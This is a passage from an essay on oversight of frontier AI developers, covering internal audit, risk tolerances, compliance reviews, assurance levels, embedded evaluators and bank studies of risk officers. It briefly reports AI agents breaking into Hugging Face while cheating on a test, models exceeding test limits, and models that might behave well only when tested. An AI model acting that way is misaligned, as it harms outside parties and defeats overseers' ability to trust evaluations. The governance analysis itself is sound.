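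The survey is better evidence of what a small field found acceptable than of what would work. The researchers chose people they considered experts, most of them specialists in AI, and did not ask them for reasons. They acknowledge that they probably favoured people they knew. They also think their abstract wording raised agreement, because it is easier to support a risk committee in principle than a particular committee with the power to delay a product. They still found the abstract wording useful. In their account, companies try out practices, some become accepted, standards bodies write them down, and legislators eventually make them compulsory. The survey was meant to help with the second step.

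At the time, Schuett and colleagues found no public evidence that any of these developers had a risk committee, a chief risk officer or an internal audit team. Progress since then has been slow. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded 12 companies, and their median score for risk governance was 20%.

### What internal auditors could add

Schuett's fullest argument is about internal audit, the subject of an article he revised for the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2024. He expects auditors to help a developer in three ways, the most important of which is finding safety practices that do not work.

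Schuett's main example is tests for dangerous capabilities, which he gives several reasons to distrust. A developer may never have tested for the capability that matters, so auditors could examine how it chooses its tests and ask what other companies run. Laboratory results may be a poor guide to how a model behaves once the public is using it. Auditors could check this by trying to predict later results from an early set, which would help executives judge how far to rely on the tests. The people who test a model during training are often the people who built it, and they may play down a worrying result without meaning to. Auditors could sit in on their discussions and question convenient interpretations. Finally, a sufficiently capable model might behave well only when it detects a test. Auditors with enough technical skill could investigate that directly, as a dedicated stress-testing team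 at Anthropic does.

Auditors could also check whether the company keeps the promises in its frontier safety framework. The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all contained commitments to pause if safeguards proved inadequate for a model's abilities. Since a pause would cost a lot of money, the people who judge the safeguards have a strong reason to find them adequate. They may follow every procedure in the framework without fulfilling its purpose. Schuett suggests that auditors attend meetings, interview staff and read documents to check whether this is happening.

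The second benefit Schuett describes is a better-informed board. He cites the events of November 2023, when OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and most of them lost their seats when he returned. According to press reports, the directors felt that Altman had withheld important information. Many details were not public, and Schuett says it is difficult to tell whether internal auditors would have changed anything. The case does show how much can depend on whether directors trust what executives tell them. Soon afterwards, OpenAI published a framework under which its new board could overrule management on certain safety decisions. Directors with that power need a source of information other than the people they might overrule.

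Internal auditors could also receive reports from whistleblowers. In Schuett's example, an engineer believes a model is showing early signs of seeking power, but the research lead wants to release it and threatens to dismiss the engineer for speaking up. The engineer could go to the auditors, who do not answer to the research lead and can take the matter to the board. Because the auditors work for the company, the engineer would not have to disclose dangerous technical details to an outsider. Schuett notes that this is not a usual task for internal auditors. It would work only if staff believed the auditors were independent.

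Schuett also discusses three limits, one of which is that audits cause delays. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and revision before it released GPT-4, and Schuett thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws in its methods. New assessments ordered by the board could then have delayed the release by further weeks or months. He argues that such a delay might also benefit the company, and notes that Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. This comparison slightly overstates the case for audits, since nobody has shown that an audit would have caught Bard's mistakes.

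Senior managers can also capture an audit team by gaining informal influence over people who are independent on paper. Schuett considers this a constant struggle in every industry, and recommends outside auditors and independent testers as a complement. The last limitation he discusses is that internal audit depends on the individuals who do it. Few people understand both auditing and frontier AI, and nobody has yet developed standard methods for auditing these companies. He suggests that developers hire some professional auditors and teach them about AI, and train some AI governance specialists to audit.

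He still does not trust companies to do this unprompted. He says developers should not "grade their own homework", and he expects that governments will eventually need to regulate them, perhaps by requiring them to have internal auditors.

### A limit to check against

Auditors need a standard to audit against. A bank's auditor can compare its loans with the limits its board has approved, but AI developers have seldom stated how much risk they are willing to take. This is the main complaint in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), by Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, most of whom worked at the nonprofit SaferAI. They found that developers' safety frameworks generally did not refer to the established literature on risk management and departed from its norms without explaining why. They warn that without a stated limit, risk can keep rising as models improve while each new step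 looks acceptable. Vaughan described much the same drift in NASA's decisions about the shuttle's seals.

Their remedy begins with a risk tolerance, a level of risk that the company commits not to exceed. In aviation, American regulators require catastrophic failures of an aircraft's systems to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Campos and colleagues think regulators should in principle set the limit for AI too, but that each company should publish its own until regulators do.

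The company then converts that limit into two measurements. A key risk indicator, usually a model's score on a test, shows how dangerous the model might be. A key control indicator shows how well the safeguards work. If the risk indicator passes a certain value, the control indicator must reach a corresponding value. In one fictional example, a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, triggers a specified level of security, which the company has calculated keeps the yearly chance of $500 million in damage below 1%. If the company cannot reach the required level, it must halt development until it can.

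The proposal's weak point is the calculation that connects a test score to a probability of damage. Campos and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that this is still difficult with current methods. They would ask panels of experts to estimate each step between the model's ability and the harm. Banks can base lending limits on decades of records of loan defaults, but AI developers have no comparable records.

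In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos and colleagues propose that each risk have an owner, a senior manager responsible for keeping it within the limit. They say the chief risk officer should run the process and challenge decisions but own no risks, because advising on a decision and also making it would be a conflict of interest. The board should provide oversight, since it can take a longer view than executives with a deadline. Auditors can be employees or outsiders, but they should come from outside the teams concerned so that they are free of the pressure colleagues put on one another. Campos and colleagues expect risk management to become "purely performative" without regular checks of this kind.

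They also suggest that a company set its limits, model the risks and prepare most safeguards before the final training run begins. Once a finished model is waiting for release, every further week of work visibly delays it, and staff come under more pressure to compromise.

### Four choices in setting up an audit team

Schuett left open how a developer would run an internal audit team. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) address that question in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*. They wrote for Arcadia Impact, a London organisation, partly to help companies follow a European code of practice, which includes assigning responsibility for assurance about severe risks. They identify four choices, each involving a trade-off.

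A company must first decide what to audit. Auditors can examine the model itself, for instance by checking whether a test of its hacking skills is valid or whether its filters withstand determined attackers. This addresses the source of the danger directly, but it requires scarce specialists and can delay a release. The findings also soon go out of date, because people keep finding new ways around a model's safeguards. And a model that passes the audit gives no protection if someone steals its weights and removes the safeguards.

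Auditors can instead examine the systems around the model, such as access controls, activity logs and the incident response team. Ordinary computer-security auditors already know how to do much of this, and these systems change more slowly than the models. Auditors can learn this way whether the company would notice an attack, but not how often attacks succeed.

Auditing governance is the cheapest option. It examines who may approve a release, who can stop it and whether bad news reaches the board. These arrangements rarely change, so the findings stay valid longest, but they can also mislead. Equifax, the American credit-reporting company, had risk registers and written incident procedures that might have satisfied an auditor who read only the procedures. Yet in 2017 hackers got in through a known weakness that the company had failed to fix. Gomez and colleagues see most value in combining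 all three kinds of audit, which is also the most expensive option.

The second choice is whether employees or an outside firm should do the audit work. Employees know the company's systems and can review secret information without it leaving the company. However, outsiders may not believe their conclusions, and an auditor recruited from the safety team may have to review controls they helped design. Hiring an outside firm to do everything is quicker and looks more independent. The British online bank Monzo started that way in 2018 and had brought most of the work in-house by 2024. For an AI developer, using an outside firm would mean sending highly sensitive information outside the company. An audit firm that also sells consulting has a reason not to upset the client.

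Gomez and colleagues favour having a chief audit executive on staff who directs the work and brings in outside specialists for particular audits, so that the most sensitive material can stay with employees. They compare this to a 2025 review by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, of a report by Anthropic on the risk that its models might sabotage its work. METR relied mainly on Anthropic's answers about a detailed list of assumptions and did not inspect most of the underlying evidence. This protected Anthropic's secrets, but METR had to take much of what it was told on trust.

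The third choice is when to audit, and this is where ordinary practice fits AI developers worst. Companies usually audit high-risk areas once a year and low-risk ones every two or three years. Gomez and colleagues report that major AI models come out roughly every 110 days. At that rate, a company that audits its safety tests every January will release about three more models before the next audit. The audit plan can also become outdated. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that criminals who used its model for cyberattacks were still closely directing the work. By November it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did most of the work.

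More frequent audits are possible but expensive, and audits of the models, which need repeating most often, are the most expensive. In a sample audit plan, Gomez and colleagues allot 100 days to one audit of a company's tests for hacking ability. If that means staff time, five auditors would need four working weeks, and the safety team would spend part of that time answering their questions. A rapid review of a single problem takes six to eight weeks, or up to half the interval between releases, and offers less certainty. Software can check some things continuously, such as whether anyone has opened a restricted file, but someone must then audit the software. Gomez and colleagues would audit governance yearly, audit whatever changes fastest more often, and automate checks on computer systems where they can.

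The last choice is how much auditors may see. Professional standards give internal auditors unrestricted access to whatever they need, but at an AI developer, each additional person with access to the model weights increases the risk of theft. Gomez and colleagues sort the information into four kinds.

| Information | Examples | What auditors can learn | Danger if it leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organisation charts, board minutes, safety policies | Who is supposed to decide | Low, mostly embarrassment |
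| Procedural | Test methods, system documentation | Whether a safeguard is well designed | Moderate, since it may help attackers |
| Operational | Interviews, incident records | Whether staff follow the procedure | Medium to high, since it reveals weak points |
| Technical | Logs, test results, code, model weights | Whether technical safeguards work | Highest, up to catastrophic misuse |

A company can limit the danger without refusing access. OpenAI let Apollo Research, an outside group that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, read the internal reasoning of two models for a limited time and at a limited rate. A company can also have auditors work in a sealed computing environment that records everything they do. Gomez and colleagues say that if the company still withholds technical evidence, the auditors should offer only limited assurance and explain what they could not check.

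### An invented release decision

In an invented example, a developer plans to release a new model in three weeks. Its framework requires testing the model on 100 hacking tasks. If the model solves 50 or more, the company may not release it until it adds stronger safeguards against misuse. The model gets 30 attempts at each task, and one success counts as solving it, because a real attacker can also keep trying. Campos and colleagues likewise call for testers of real models to work as hard to draw out a model's abilities as an attacker would.

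The model solves 42 tasks. The research lead, who owns this risk, reports a score of 42% and recommends release. The chief risk officer's staff compare the score with the limit, and the chief risk officer tells the board's risk committee that the model is within it.

That month, the internal auditors happen to be examining the company's hacking tests. They compare the framework with the computer logs and find that the testers made 10 attempts at each task instead of the required 30. Someone had cut the number because computing time was short, and had not recorded the decision.

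The difference could easily matter. If the model has a 2% chance of success per attempt on 25 of the 58 unsolved tasks, its chance of solving each of those 25 in 20 further attempts is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. On average, it would solve about eight more tasks, which would bring it to the limit of 50.

The chief audit executive tells the audit committee that the company ran the test incorrectly, so the score of 42% does not show that the model is within the limit. She tells the research lead and the chief risk officer the same day so that they can start correcting the problem. The auditors do not estimate the true score or declare the model dangerous.

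The research lead orders a new test with all 30 attempts, which will take nine days. He also starts work on the stronger safeguards in case the company needs them. The chief risk officer withdraws his earlier statement and tells the risk committee that nobody knows whether the model is over the limit. He objects to the release date and has his staff check whether the testers cut corners on other tests. He also has to explain why his staff accepted the first score without looking at the logs.

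The chief executive asks the risk committee to keep the release date and let the testers finish afterwards, because no test has shown that the model is over the limit. Agreeing would repeat the practice that the *Columbia* investigators criticised at NASA, where engineers had to show that the shuttle was unsafe. The board has given the committee the power to hold back a release, and the committee postpones this one until the new result arrives.

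If the model now scores 53%, the release waits until the chief risk officer's staff have checked that the stronger safeguards are in place and working. If it scores 46%, the release can go ahead. Even then, the auditors keep their finding open until the company has changed its procedure so that nobody can submit a score based on too few attempts. A few months later, they return to check whether the change has lasted.

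Several things had to go right. The auditors reported to the audit committee while the release was before the risk committee, so the two committees had to talk within days. The auditors also needed the logs, because they would have learned nothing from the written procedure, which was sound. Above all, they had to be auditing the right test in the right month. If they had audited it only once a year, with a new model every 110 days, two out of three releases would have gone out before they checked.

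## The case for relying on outside scrutiny instead

In the hypothetical release decision, the chief audit executive and everyone she reported to worked for the developer. Supporters of outside scrutiny think this is a basic weakness that better reporting lines cannot remove. They accept that a developer needs its own people to manage risk, but they would rather the public relied on outsiders who can inspect the company and publish what they find.

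### Why insiders may not be enough

People who favour outside scrutiny doubt that formal structures always do what they are meant to do. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations often adopt a department or procedure because other people expect a well-run organisation to have one. Adopting it brings trust and money whether or not it improves the work. If it would interfere with the work, managers keep the two separate, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. A committee, for example, stays on the organisation chart while managers make the decisions elsewhere and discourage close inspection, which would expose the gap.

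The accounting scholar Michael Power described something similar in *The Audit Society* (1997), a study of the spread of auditing in Britain. Auditors often could not judge the work itself, such as teaching or medical care, so they checked whether the organisation had a system for controlling it. Organisations responded by producing records that auditors could check. Power called these audits "rituals of verification", which reassure people but give them little information about the work.

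In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to eight voluntary commitments with the White House. A year later, MIT Technology Review's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What’s changed?* (2024) reported more testing by people who try to make models misbehave, but no meaningful transparency or accountability. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, who reviewed the companies' replies, said it was unclear whether they would have taken the same measures without the commitments.

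Outsiders cannot easily tell when a structure is symbolic. A risk committee that has never delayed a release may be symbolic, or it may never have seen a release that needed delaying. A committee set up for appearances can also gain real influence later if its members take the job seriously.

Even in a well-intentioned company, the people who monitor risk depend on their employer for salary, shares and promotion. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for violating its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Balesni wrote that his former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed his account. Whoever is right, staff who believe Balesni will probably say less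 to both internal auditors and outsiders.

The last part of the argument would hold even if every insider were honest and brave. A developer's shareholders can lose only what they have invested, but the harm from its models may be much larger and fall on other people. Suppose a company worth $50 billion expects to earn $1 billion from releasing a model that has a 1% chance of causing $200 billion of damage to others. The company's own expected loss is $0.5 billion, so the release looks profitable, but the expected damage to others is $2 billion. Directors who considered only the shareholders would approve the release, and the internal auditors could truthfully report that the company had stayed within the limit its board had set.

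Developers' mistakes have already harmed outsiders. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI ran the test. Some developers have bodies that are supposed to consider the public as well as investors, such as OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. These bodies help protect outsiders only if their members are willing to give up a lot of the company's revenue.

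A government could respond by making risk committees and internal auditors compulsory. The legal scholars Luca Enriques and Dirk Zetzsche criticised that approach in *Quack Corporate Governance, Round III?* (2015), a paper on the bank board rules that the European Union adopted after the financial crisis. They doubted that lawmakers had good evidence for the detailed requirements they imposed on every bank, and urged supervisors not to apply them rigidly. A law that requires a committee to meet can't easily make its members ask awkward questions. The same objection applies to compulsory outside audits of AI developers, which have no long record of success either.

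### Checking a company against its own promises

The most modest alternative is a third-party compliance review, in which an outside body checks whether a developer follows its own frontier safety framework. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) sets out how such reviews could work. Schuett, a leading supporter of internal audit, co-wrote the paper, so at least one such supporter does not see the two as competing approaches. Anthropic and G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, had already committed to commissioning such reviews.

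Homewood and colleagues expect a review to change behaviour before it produces any findings, because research in other fields suggests that employees perform better when they expect an audit. Staff may also tell a reviewer about problems they have kept from senior management. A published review could also reassure competitors. Some developers define acceptable risk partly by what rival companies have released, so evidence that rivals are keeping their promises might reduce the pressure to release a model early.

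A company could commission anything from a token review to a thorough one. Homewood and colleagues outline three versions, in which "Big Four" refers to the four largest accounting firms.

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A Big Four firm | A Big Four firm and a firm that tests AI models | A Big Four firm and specialists in the relevant risks |
| Evidence | Documents such as organisation charts | Also internal reports and staff interviews | Also evidence of daily practice, and technical systems |
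| What the public learns | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| If the company has broken its rules | No delay | It delays certain actions until it complies in a few key areas | It delays certain actions until it complies in key areas |
| Timing | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

The minimalist version closely resembles what Meyer and Rowan described. An accounting firm reads the organisation chart, the company announces that a review has taken place, and nothing else happens. The comprehensive version could catch much more. In the hypothetical release decision, reviewers with access to the computer logs could have seen that the testers had made too few attempts. But a yearly review would miss most releases, as would a yearly internal audit.

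A compliance review also takes the framework as given, so a developer that promises very little passes if it keeps its promise. Homewood and colleagues distinguish compliance from adequacy, meaning whether the framework is good enough to control the danger, and address only compliance. In the example of the $200 billion accident, an outside compliance reviewer would have had no more grounds to object than the internal auditors.

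### Four levels of assurance

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want auditors to check a developer's claims and to compare its practices with the law and industry best practice. The audit would cover the whole company, including its computer security, the models it uses only internally, and how it makes safety decisions. The risks in scope range from criminal misuse and model theft to social harms such as addiction to AI.

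An audit can involve an afternoon with a few documents or months of investigation, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves. The levels depend mainly on how much the auditors have to take on trust.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for all frontier developers. This level matches the most thorough outside assessments of AI that existed when they wrote their paper. The auditors see some non-public information, but they depend heavily on what the company tells them, and their conclusions mainly cover a particular system.

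At AAL-2 the auditors need more non-public information and rely less on the company's statements. They also look beyond the individual system to risks across the company. Brundage and colleagues want the most advanced developers to reach this level soon.

AAL-3 requires access broad enough to assess the full range of relevant systems, procedures and risks, with few assumptions left unchecked. At AAL-4, auditors must also be able to rule out that the company is deceiving them about anything important. Neither level is feasible yet. Reaching them would take new technical methods as well as the company's consent, and Brundage and colleagues ask governments, philanthropists and developers to fund the research.

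In the hacking test from the invented release decision, for example, an auditor with little access would probably accept the company's word that its testers had made 30 attempts at each task, while an auditor with the logs could count the attempts. To reach AAL-4, the auditor would also need a way to know that nobody had altered the logs.

Depending on the level, auditors might need to interview staff and see a model's internal workings, its training records, minutes of the company's meetings, and how the company divides its computing power between projects. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises, under a strict confidentiality agreement. AI tools might summarise material the company cannot show any outsider, but auditors would then have to trust the summary.

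To address the problem of timing, they also propose that each finding state the conditions under which it holds and lapse when those conditions change. Auditors would examine slow-changing matters such as governance at intervals, carry out extra reviews after a major release or serious incident, and use software to monitor whatever changes daily. This suits AI better than an annual certificate, but it requires many more auditors and a company that lets them stay.

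The proposal comes partly from people who would do this work, including staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which assess AI models, and of UL Solutions, a product-testing company. Their experience equips them to judge what an audit needs, but their organisations would gain money or influence if developers accepted the proposal.

### Evaluators inside the company

In an essay published on 12 September 2026, "We Must Pace the Frontier", Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to hosting outside evaluators on its premises. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same and give them "employee-like access". These embedded evaluators would belong to an outside organisation but work inside the developer, where they could watch a model during training and talk to the people building it.

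The idea responds to a gap in earlier testing. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), points out that outside evaluators had mostly examined models shortly before release, through the same kind of connection customers use. Much of the danger now comes from how developers use models internally, as in the Hugging Face attack. GovAI recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter.

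Anthropic moved first, six days after the essay appeared. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) named the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator with access comparable to an employee's. Each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that nobody had yet set standards for what such evaluators may see, how they should report or who should pay them.

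OpenAI took longer. On 16 November it announced four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI selects which staff they may speak to |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which is training by reward | A narrower scope than METR had proposed |
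| Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks; no published results about models OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire, which studies how models work inside | Training runs, to find and correct unwanted behaviour | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

These arrangements fall well short of Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the laboratory's access is not "employee-like". Its staff can ask for more, but OpenAI decides. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read the internal messages OpenAI's employees send one another (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's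 team, the team must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, so a worried employee would gain little from contacting them.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce and OpenAI have agreed that a fuller assessment should follow in early 2027. A pilot is a reasonable start when neither side has done this before, but none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. An internal audit team would normally check this first.

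The assessors did win some useful rights. According to terms that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so publicly. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits to readers as an essential part of the agreement.

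### Who pays the outsiders

Outside auditors have their own history of failure. Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, approved the accounts of the energy company Enron until shortly before it collapsed in December 2001. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other services. Andersen had also taken over much of Enron's internal audit work, so one firm held two jobs that were supposed to check each other. Carl Bass, one of Andersen's accounting specialists, objected to some of Enron's methods, and after Enron complained, Andersen stopped him from advising on the account. In 2002 Congress barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit and created a public board to inspect them. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar board for AI.

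Better evidence on payment comes from Gujarat, in western India, where factories hired and paid the firms that measured their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year experiment. They randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of the readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely than those hired by the factories to report falsely that a factory was within the legal limit, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so payment may not explain the whole effect. Rechecking is also easier for chimney smoke than for the safety of an AI model. Still, the experiment suggests that outside audits can work much better when the company does not choose and pay the auditor.

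Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture takes the older form. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for now, though it would prefer government or pooled funding in the long run, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*. The two companies have also run a joint business group since December 2025. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes an open letter in which evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. The Enron case suggests that the letter's signatories are right, although the rule would suit several nonprofits that already refuse payment and might compete with Accenture for this role.

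METR and Transluce take no money from OpenAI for their assessments, which removes one source of pressure. But both still need the company's permission to work there, and an evaluator that publishes a harsh report may worry that it won't be invited back. METR has also accepted free use of developers' models. Goodfire's position raises a different question. Mowshowitz cites a press report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

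Few outside organisations can assess frontier AI developers. CNBC describes the field as a handful of small groups, mostly nonprofits, and asks who will pay for them to grow. Ordinary assurance firms have more staff but generally know less about frontier models. Avani Desai, who runs the cybersecurity assessment firm Schellman, complains in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that September's voluntary White House accord calls for outside assessments without defining who is qualified or what independence means. She recommends minimum qualifications and, where appropriate, accreditation. Schellman sells accredited AI assurance and could profit from such rules, but her complaint about the missing definitions is fair.

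### What outsiders need from insiders

Outsiders also tend to arrive late and see little. When METR and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI initially gave them two days on site and later extended this to six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The investigators had so much material to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. An internal auditor could have spent months on the same records, but would not have been free to publish the result.

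Every outsider with deep access could also leak information. Homewood and colleagues describe an insider at Amazon Web Services who noticed a weakness during a security review and later used it to access customer data at the bank Capital One. AI models can also go beyond the intended limits of outside tests. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that its models had done so in tests run by two outside partners. Embedding evaluators reduces both dangers because they work on the developer's own secured equipment, but it also gives the developer more control over what they see.

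Financial auditors have long saved time by using other people's work. International auditing standards let them draw on a company's internal audit if they judge it competent and objective enough. They can then spend more time on the riskiest accounts, but their opinion depends partly on the company's employees. Outside assessors of AI also depend on company staff. Transluce's project at OpenAI consists largely of examining tests that OpenAI's staff designed and ran. If those staff keep poor records, Transluce will have less to examine.

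The agreement between Transluce and OpenAI also depends on a board committee. Transluce can take disputes about access or redactions to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will receive the full report, but the public version will leave out every result about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If Transluce finds something alarming in one of those models, the public will have to rely on the committee to act.

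## Do risk committees and chief risk officers reduce risk?

Studies conflict on whether companies with risk committees or chief risk officers get into less trouble. Nearly all the statistical evidence comes from banks. Listed American banks publish the names of their senior officers, the pay of the top five and details of their board committees, and the crisis of 2007–2008 tested hundreds of these banks at once. One study links powerful risk officers to lower risk, another links the appointment of a risk officer to riskier holdings, and a third found no measurable benefit when the law made banks create these posts.

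### The officer's rank and pay

The most detailed favourable evidence comes from Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*. They measured the chief risk officer's standing as well as whether the bank had one, because banks might appoint risk managers merely to satisfy supervisors while traders and executives keep the real power.

Their sample was 72 listed bank holding companies (parent companies that own banks), which held 78% of the American banking system's assets at the end of 2007. For each year from 1994 to 2009, they collected six facts about each company. Four concerned the chief risk officer: whether the company had one, whether the officer was an executive, whether the officer was among the five best-paid executives, and how the officer's pay, excluding shares and options, compared with the chief executive's. The other two concerned the board committee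 that oversaw risk: whether at least one independent member had worked in finance, and whether it met more often than the average committee.

Ellul and Yerramilli combined the six facts into a risk management index. They took the weights from principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted sum that best captures how several measures rise and fall together. A bank with a well-paid risk officer of executive rank and a busy, experienced committee scores high.

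The details show why standing matters. Only 40% of these companies had a chief risk officer in 1994, and all of them did by 2008. But even in 2009, the officer was among the five best-paid executives at fewer than half of them. In about 69% of cases over the whole period, no independent director on the committee had a background in finance.

One component is partly guesswork, because companies disclose pay only for their five highest-paid executives. When a risk officer was not among them, Ellul and Yerramilli assumed the officer's pay was just below the fifth-highest. This probably overstates the standing of the weakest officers, which should make a link between standing and risk harder to find.

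The main outcome was tail risk, the average fall in a company's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year (about 12 days). Tail risk averaged 4.7%. Companies with a higher index in 2005 and 2006 had lower tail risk in 2007 and 2008, as well as fewer bad loans, higher profits and better share returns. An increase of one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) in the index was associated with about 10.6% lower tail risk.

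Over the longer period from 1995 to 2010, the same increase was associated with 5.4% to 13.2% lower tail risk the following year, depending on the method. For an average bank, the typical loss on a very bad day would fall from 4.7% to between 4.1% and 4.4%. The larger estimate comes from comparing each bank with itself in other years, which controls for lasting differences between banks, such as a cautious culture. These reductions are useful but too small to make a reckless bank safe.

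An earlier draft, Ellul and Yerramilli (2010), also titled *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, covered 74 companies and used an index with five components. It reported that banks with a high index had also held fewer of the private mortgage securities at the centre of the crisis and traded fewer derivatives. In the later version, the link with mortgage securities disappeared once the researchers accounted for the disproportionate holdings of the very largest banks, and the link with derivatives trading was no longer statistically significant. Banks with strong risk officers did better in the crisis, but the study does not clearly show that they did so by avoiding those securities.

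A bank's caution may explain both its lower risk and its well-paid risk officer, even if the officer makes little difference. Ellul and Yerramilli found some support for this explanation after Russia's financial crisis of 1998. The banks hit hardest did not strengthen their risk management most, although that would be expected if banks learned from their losses. Their risk management index remained lower than other banks' for years afterwards.

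To separate the officer's influence from the bank's culture, Ellul and Yerramilli predicted each bank's later index from how much other banks of a similar size had raised theirs between 1998 and 2000. A bank's own culture should not affect what its peers did, but a bank often changes along with its peers. Banks with a higher predicted index had lower risk. This method works only if whatever moved the peers affected the bank's later risk solely through its index. That is debatable, since Congress loosened the rules on banks' business in 1999, and the change may have affected large and small banks differently. Ellul and Yerramilli themselves think the officer's influence and the bank's culture both matter in practice and are very hard to tell apart.

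The study also does not show whether the officer or the committee matters more. When the researchers split the index, higher relative pay for the officer was associated with higher profits during the crisis, while a more experienced and active committee was associated with fewer bad loans and lower tail risk. Over the longer period, neither part was statistically significant on its own when they compared each bank with itself over time.

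### Whom the officer answers to

A well-paid risk officer may still have to report warnings to the executive whose plans cause the danger. In *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) tested whether the reporting line matters. They studied 372 American banks from July 2007 to December 2008, when the average bank's shares fell 38%. In this sample, neither a risk committee nor a chief risk officer on the executive board made a significant difference to shareholders' losses.

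Details of whom the chief risk officer reported to were available for only 85 banks, mostly larger ones, whose shares lost 26% on average. After allowing for size, capital and other differences, returns were about 24 percentage points higher at banks where the officer reported to the board, and about 28 points lower at banks where the officer reported to the chief executive, than at banks with neither reporting line. Profits showed the same pattern.

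These effects are very large, but they rest on only thirteen banks, seven where the risk officer reported to the board and six where the officer reported to the chief executive. With so few, one bank's collapse or lucky escape could shift the result considerably. Directors who insist on hearing directly from their risk officer may also be more careful in other ways, and Aebi and colleagues acknowledge that they could not rule this out statistically. I would treat the finding as a reason to prefer having risk officers report to the board, but not as a measure of how much it helps.

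About twenty of the 85 banks had a risk committee. Simply having one was associated with returns about 31 points lower, but each meeting the committee held in 2006 was associated with returns about 5 points higher. Taken literally, this means a committee had to meet seven times a year before its bank did better than a bank with none, and the average committee met about four times. The sample is too small to support a rule of seven meetings, but the pattern suggests that an inactive committee does not protect a bank.

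Evidence on directors' financial expertise is mixed. Aebi and colleagues found that banks with more directors from finance tended to do worse in the crisis, though the link was often not significant. Hau and Thum, by contrast, found that German banks with more competent supervisory boards lost less, a result they restate in *Is Insufficient Supervisory Board Competence a Risk Factor for Banks* (2024). A financial background may help directors understand a dangerous investment, but former bankers may still favour it.

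Aebi and colleagues measured shareholders' losses rather than how much risk the bank took. They also warn that a risk officer with the power to restrain the chief executive may reduce returns in normal years. A board would have to accept those lower returns long before it could see any benefit.

### Risk officers and new derivatives

In *The Hazards of Expert Control*, a study of large American banks between 1995 and 2010, Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017) found that banks which appointed a chief risk officer went on to hold more of the newer kinds of derivative. A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as whether a borrower repays a loan. Banks can use derivatives to protect themselves or to gamble, and some of the newer kinds caused heavy losses in the crisis.

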